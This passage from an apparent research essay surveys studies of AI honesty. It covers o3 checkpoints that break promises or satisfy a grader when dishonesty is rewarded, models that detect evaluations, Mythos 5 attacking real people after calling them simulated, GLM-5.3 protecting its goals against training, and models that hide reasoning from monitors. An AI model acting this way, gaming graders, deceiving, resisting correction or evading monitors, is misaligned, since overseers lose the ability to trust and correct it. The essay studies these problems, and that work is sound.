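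Even so, the early checkpoint often broke promises before it saw any documents. Both sets of documents lowered its rate of broken promises well below that original level, probably because they discussed honesty so much. The late checkpoint's 87%, however, was close to its rate before it saw any documents. In these results, a model that was already often dishonest became one whose honesty depended on the grader, so they don't show training replacing an internalized norm with calculation.

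The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. In one transcript from the first task, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that the grader only ran the tests. It promised never to use the tool, then used it.

These results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers also had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, so if another model showed no gap, the documents might simply have failed to change its beliefs. This is less of a problem when comparing checkpoints, because they were all given the same documents. The documents might have changed later checkpoints' beliefs more, but the researchers checked this and found that it didn't adequately explain the increase.

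### Rewarding good conduct directly

While the o3 run focused on capabilities, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when a small part of training rewards good conduct. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, they chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations that called for these traits in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering, along with criteria for grading the answers. These conversations replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

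The trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and beneficial behavior developed independently of the training data. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

In a stricter experiment, where all the new conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests, many of them unrelated to health. On a test of cheating in impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less cheating, it scored 0.40 and the comparison model scored 0.14. The conversations alone did not produce such gains. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the multi-field conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, scores did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they examined.

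A habit tied to health questions would probably not reduce cheating in code. But a model that follows the grader might still cheat less in code if it learned from the health conversations that graders dislike dishonesty in general. It would do especially well on tests it recognized as tests. An earlier study of training against scheming gives some reason for concern. Apollo Research says that the training greatly reduced covert misbehavior without eliminating it, but that models' growing ability to recognize the tests complicated the results. Højmark and colleagues report that the benefits also carried over less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

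Jagadeesh and colleagues then tested whether the good conduct would last under pressure. When they instructed the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, a loss of 64%, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336, a loss of 26%. Both models responded about equally to an instruction to be a careful adviser, so the training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

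The researchers also trained models to give bad medical advice. The model with beneficial traits got worse at health questions too, but its general conduct worsened much less than that of a model without those traits. Its score on a set of alignment questions fell by 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the other model. However, the other model had not gone through any of this reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning might make conduct harder to change, whatever behavior the training rewards.

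In these tests, the model's default behavior was hard to change, which is some evidence of internalization. But instructing a model to behave badly doesn't give it anything to gain from doing so. A more direct test would be to give this model Højmark and colleagues' documents and see whether it stays honest after learning that the grader rewards dishonesty.

### Suspecting a test and acting on the suspicion

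A model that complies only when someone is watching should behave well in safety tests as long as it recognizes them. A model has *evaluation awareness* when it recognizes or suspects that it is being tested. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares the problem to psychology experiments in which people change their behavior because they know researchers are studying them.

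Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Anthropic's own report on the model uses a narrower measure, the share of transcripts in which awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more indicating such a connection. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus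 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic's report gives little or no information about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

A subject can suspect a test without behaving differently because of it. In the wallet experiment, an employee might notice a security camera and write to the owner just as they would have without one. In its published principles, Anthropic asks Claude for this kind of consistency. Claude may point out that it could be in a test, but Anthropic asks it to act as if the consequences may be real.

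Suppose a model misbehaves in ten of 1,000 test cases and suspects a test in 960 of them. If suspicion doesn't affect its behavior, it misbehaves about 1% of the time in real use too. But if all ten incidents occurred in the 40 cases where it suspected nothing, it misbehaves 25% of the time when it thinks a situation is real. If it had suspected a test in only 400 cases, that rate could be at most 1.7%. Widespread suspicion is therefore a problem even if it doesn't affect behavior, because it leaves testers with few examples of how the model behaves without it.

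A high rate of suspicion in tests doesn't mean that a model can tell tests from real use. If it suspected a test in 96% of ordinary conversations as well, its suspicion would be almost useless for telling the two apart. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would then behave well in nearly all conversations. Delton and colleagues' agents are similar, in that they cooperate because they can't be sure an encounter is one-shot.

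Suspicion can also make behavior worse. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real, uninvolved people by tampering with software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that when AISI recreated the situation in simulations, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The belief that nothing was real may have led to the attacks, or the model may have been making excuses. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

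Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The online post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research had already seen so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

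To find out whether suspicion of being tested changes a model's behavior, researchers need to change the model's belief while keeping the scenario the same. Comparing transcripts with and without signs of suspicion is not enough, because an artificial-looking scenario may both arouse suspicion and change behavior for other reasons. Højmark and colleagues suggest that researchers could use their method to study other tendencies that evaluation awareness would otherwise obscure.

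### Protecting a goal from training

In Apollo Research's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions in training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted.

This kind of reasoning combines calculation with something like internalization, because the model calculates in order to protect a norm. For example, a model that values honesty might give a grader the answer the grader expects so that training won't weaken that value. Højmark and colleagues' method would probably classify this model as reward-seeking, because it measures whether a model follows the grader, not whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

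Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Even a well-meaning model could misunderstand what its developers want, and protecting its goals would make the mistake harder for them to correct.

### Does more reasoning make models less cooperative?

Bear and Rand's dual-process cooperators cooperate by default but defect when they stop to think and see that defecting is safe. Researchers can test this pattern more directly in language models than in people, because they can control how much a model writes before it answers. Li and Shirado (2025) ran such a test in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, using the public goods game from Rand, Greene and Nowak's experiments.

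OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed to the common project in 96% of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in 33% when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first answer lowered cooperation by about 58%. Deliberation has a much smaller effect on people, about three percentage points in Rand's 2019 analysis.

Li and Shirado then compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models. The table gives the percentage of 100 trials in which each model cooperated.

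| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma, without → with reasoning | Public goods game, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

The OpenAI and Google models behaved as if they cooperated by default and selfish reasoning overrode that default. DeepSeek V3 cooperated little even before reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated almost as often after reasoning as before, although it gave away less when it could divide money as it liked (32% after reasoning, 41% before). The effect of reasoning therefore depends heavily on the model.

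Developers train models with and without reasoning differently, so the two groups may differ in more than how long they think. The experiment with GPT-4o avoids this problem because it used the same model throughout. But GPT-4o itself divided the decision into steps, and in one trial the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". A model that follows such a plan may be carrying out an instruction to be selfish rather than discovering through reasoning that defection benefits it.

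The models also had no money to gain. Many textbooks include these games and give defection as the standard answer for a rational player, so a reasoning model may defect because it treats the game as an exam question. Testing whether a model had internalized cooperation would require a task in which defecting helped it achieve something it was actually trying to do, as in the promise experiment. All of these models are also several generations old.

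Reasoning affected punishment too. When one player treated another unfairly, GPT-4o gave up some of its own payoff to punish the offender in 98% of trials, while o1 did so in 59%. Google's reasoning model also punished less, but results for DeepSeek and Claude varied between games. But in Mieth and colleagues' experiment with people, distraction reduced punishment, so deliberation doesn't have a consistent effect on enforcing norms.

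Li and Shirado also had groups of four models play ten rounds of the public goods game. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less. But all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. Similarly, in the simplest evolutionary model, calculators do better than internalizers within mixed groups, but groups of internalizers do better than groups of calculators. GPT-4o's cooperation was conditional, though. It contributed less and less when it played with o1, while o1 contributed somewhat more.

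### What readable reasoning can reveal

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning can show calculation directly. Højmark and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the reward-seeking experiments, gives an example. A user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray text suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. Without the written reasoning, this answer could have looked like a simple mistake.

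The absence of such reasoning is much weaker evidence. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, they took such actions without mentioning the grader. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading.

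Reasoning that does mention a grader isn't conclusive either, because a model may think about how it is being graded and then do what the user asked anyway. Højmark and colleagues add that written reasoning often doesn't match the final action well. A model's stated reason may also be a poor justification for something it was going to do regardless, as Mythos 5's claims about simulated people show.

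Newer models also need to write out less of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best model tested earlier managed problems that would take about six minutes. Judging whether a grader is likely to notice a shortcut is probably easier than many of these problems, so a model could do it without any sign of it in its written reasoning.

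Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on this work, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI's researchers expected.

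For now, reading a model's reasoning still helps. In earlier tests, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was much more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading when compared with its reasoning. Someone who saw only the outputs would have missed the discrepancy. The OpenAI paper *monitoring monitorability* reports that monitors do better when they can also ask a model follow-up questions and read its reasoning about them.

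Researchers can also intervene in a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. In tests Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5, the model internally distinguished environments that were easier to exploit for reward from harder ones, and did so more as training went on. When the researchers counteracted its internal representation of the grader, it behaved differently and earned less reward. Such interventions can also disrupt other abilities, but the result suggests that the model earned some of its reward by keeping track of the grader, whether or not it wrote about doing so.
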